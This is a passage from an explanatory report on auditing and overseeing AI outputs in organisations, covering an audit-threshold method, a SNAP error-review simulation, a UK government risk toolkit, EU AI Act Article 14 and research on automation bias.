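With a target of 10%, a step size of 0.01 and spot checks on 5% of the high-confidence decisions, each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.001. Each error found in a spot check raises it by 0.17, because spot checks catch only about one in 20 errors among the high-confidence decisions. The adjustments cancel out when about 10% of all errors go unaudited.

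Gibbs and colleagues prove that the unaudited share differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/spot-check rate)/expected number of errors

The guarantee does not depend on how errors arise or how good the confidence scores are. If the scores were worthless, the method would still reach the 10% target, but only by auditing about 90% of the decisions.

With these settings, the bound is 120 divided by the number of errors. For the company's 4,000 errors a month, the bound is 3 percentage points, so between 7% and 13% of errors would go unaudited on average. For 500 errors, it is 24 points, which is too wide to be useful. When errors are rare, Gibbs and colleagues suggest limiting unaudited errors as a share of all decisions instead. For 100,000 decisions, that share would exceed its target by at most 0.12 percentage points. Both guarantees hold on average over the method's random choices,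 so a single month could be worse.

The most important assumption is that an audit always corrects the error. The method controls the unchecked share (u), which equals acceptance (a) only if this assumption holds. If auditors find 70% of the errors in the decisions they check, a 10% target for u gives an acceptance of 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. The method may also miss its target if auditors overlook more errors in the spot checks than elsewhere, because the threshold would then be set too low. This is plausible, since errors are rarest among high-confidence decisions and people tend to miss rare errors.

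In tests on screening chatbot responses, annotating interviews and labelling data, the unaudited share generally stayed close to the target, although it was slightly too high on a set of attempts to trick chatbots. The method also needed fewer audits than random selection. But the tests treated a recorded human label, or in the interview task a stronger AI model's score, as the auditor's correct verdict, so they did not measure how the method performs when auditors make mistakes.

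### A simulation of food-benefit reviews

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares ways of directing reviewers who detect errors imperfectly. SNAP is the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost. Here caseworkers and applicants make the mistakes, and AI is a possible control.

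The simulation uses government records of errors from 2024 and compares three ways to review cases before payment:

- A statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income. Each part takes ten minutes, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it.
- AI flags specific discrepancies. It finds 80% of the errors that it could detect from the file, and 80% of its flags are genuine. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the genuine ones.
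- Reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

Of the 49 jurisdictions studied (48 states and Washington, D.C.), 27 started at or above 6%. The combined approach brought 26 of them below 6%, while risk ranking alone did so for 25 and AI flags alone for 19. In the 25 where both the combined approach and risk ranking succeeded, risk ranking cost a median of about seven times as much as the combined approach. AI flags alone did worse because Chohlas-Wood assumed AI can't detect information missing from the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned.

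The next table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions fall below 6% when one assumption changes. With risk ranking alone, the number is 25 in every case.

| Assumption | AI flags alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |

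A reviewer's failure harms the combined approach slightly more than the AI's failure does. If the AI misses the only error in a case, a reviewer may still find it in the later search, but if a reviewer dismisses a genuine flag, nobody looks at that case again.

Much of the sevenfold cost difference comes from the assumption that checking a flag is quicker and more successful than an ordinary search. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of an ordinary search from 50% to 80%, the same as for flags, risk ranking cost 2.8 times as much as the combined approach. The combined approach still cost less in most jurisdictions under every assumption tested.

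The 80% detection rate is a guess, because no AI model read a case file in this study. The costs leave out building the AI system and correcting the errors found. Most of the starting error rates are lower than the official ones, which makes the 6% limit easier to reach in the simulation than in practice. The study is a good reason to run a trial, but a state could not base a budget on the sevenfold figure.

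### The Cabinet Office toolkit

Organisations often choose controls without estimating losses. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025) describes how a UK Cabinet Office team did this for Assist, a generative AI tool for government communicators. The team surveyed users, read samples of their prompts and held workshops to identify more than 100 things that could go wrong. It judged how likely and how severe each one was and kept 33 as priorities. It reviews these in a 45-minute meeting every fortnight and drops any that have not materialised.

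The toolkit has no numerical loss model. The team could rank risks by its expectations, and it revised the ratings as it learned more. But those ratings would not show whether mandatory training avoids more loss per pound than, say, better prompts.

However, the team found risks that the four-factor formula leaves out. In one case the team imagined, AI has taken over all of an employee's easy tasks, so the employee spends the whole day on demanding work and becomes exhausted. No output is wrong, so N × p × a × L gives a loss of zero. A workshop is a sensible way to find such risks, and an organisation can still estimate frequencies and costs for the risks that do involve wrong output.

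The toolkit also recommends that reviewers of AI output have relevant expertise, enough time, and the authority to challenge the output. These conditions affect different parts of the model. Reviewers without enough time skip checks, which raises u. Reviewers without expertise miss errors, which lowers d. A reviewer without authority may find an error but be unable to stop anyone from acting on it, so the error escapes even though the check succeeded.

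### Article 14 of the AI Act

For some uses, EU law requires human oversight whether or not it passes a cost test. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing loan applications. An office chatbot that drafts ordinary letters would not usually count as high-risk.

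The article requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. But it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them days beforehand (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

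In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a preprint written partly in response to Article 14, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To do this, an organisation would have to measure something close to a and L with and without the overseer. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A company could then name an overseer for every system and barely reduce its expected loss.

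### Warnings, training and forced judgment

Warnings are the easiest way to encourage checking, but the evidence that they work is poor. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a randomised trial involving clinical decisions. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, suggests that users may stop noticing repeated disclaimers, or take them as a sign of honesty and trust the tool more. A standard disclaimer also appears on both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users decide which to check.

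Making people generally more sceptical of AI may not help either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment that warned people about AI as a source before they read false information from it. The warning reduced their trust in AI but not the influence of the false information on their reasoning. An organisation that measured an awareness campaign by asking staff how much they trust the tool could therefore see an improvement while unchecked acceptance stayed the same.

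Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In the Pakistani trial that NEJM Clinician summarised, trained physicians still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether training helps.

Information about particular outputs or a person's own mistakes looks more promising. Reliability ratings for each case helped the physicians in the later trial, and feedback on earlier solutions seemed to help the participants working with coding agents.

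Explanations help under narrower conditions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants. In those studies, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the search model, in which a check is worthwhile at lower error rates if it takes less effort. A link to the relevant line of an order record probably makes checking easy enough, but a page of reasoning about why the refund is correct may not.

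Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, this has reduced automation bias in single-decision tasks more reliably than explanations have. But three versions of it failed in an experiment where 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept an answer unchecked.

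Forced judgment also takes time on every output, right or wrong. If it added one minute to each of the company's 100,000 drafts, it would cost £40,000 a month in staff time, and acceptance would have to fall from 65% to 40% to cover that cost. The case is much stronger for the 5,000 high-stakes decisions, which cause an expected loss of £200,000. Even if forming an independent view took ten minutes per decision, it would cost £20,000, and acceptance would only have to fall from 40% to 36%. The company can test whether acceptance falls that far by seeding errors before and after the change.
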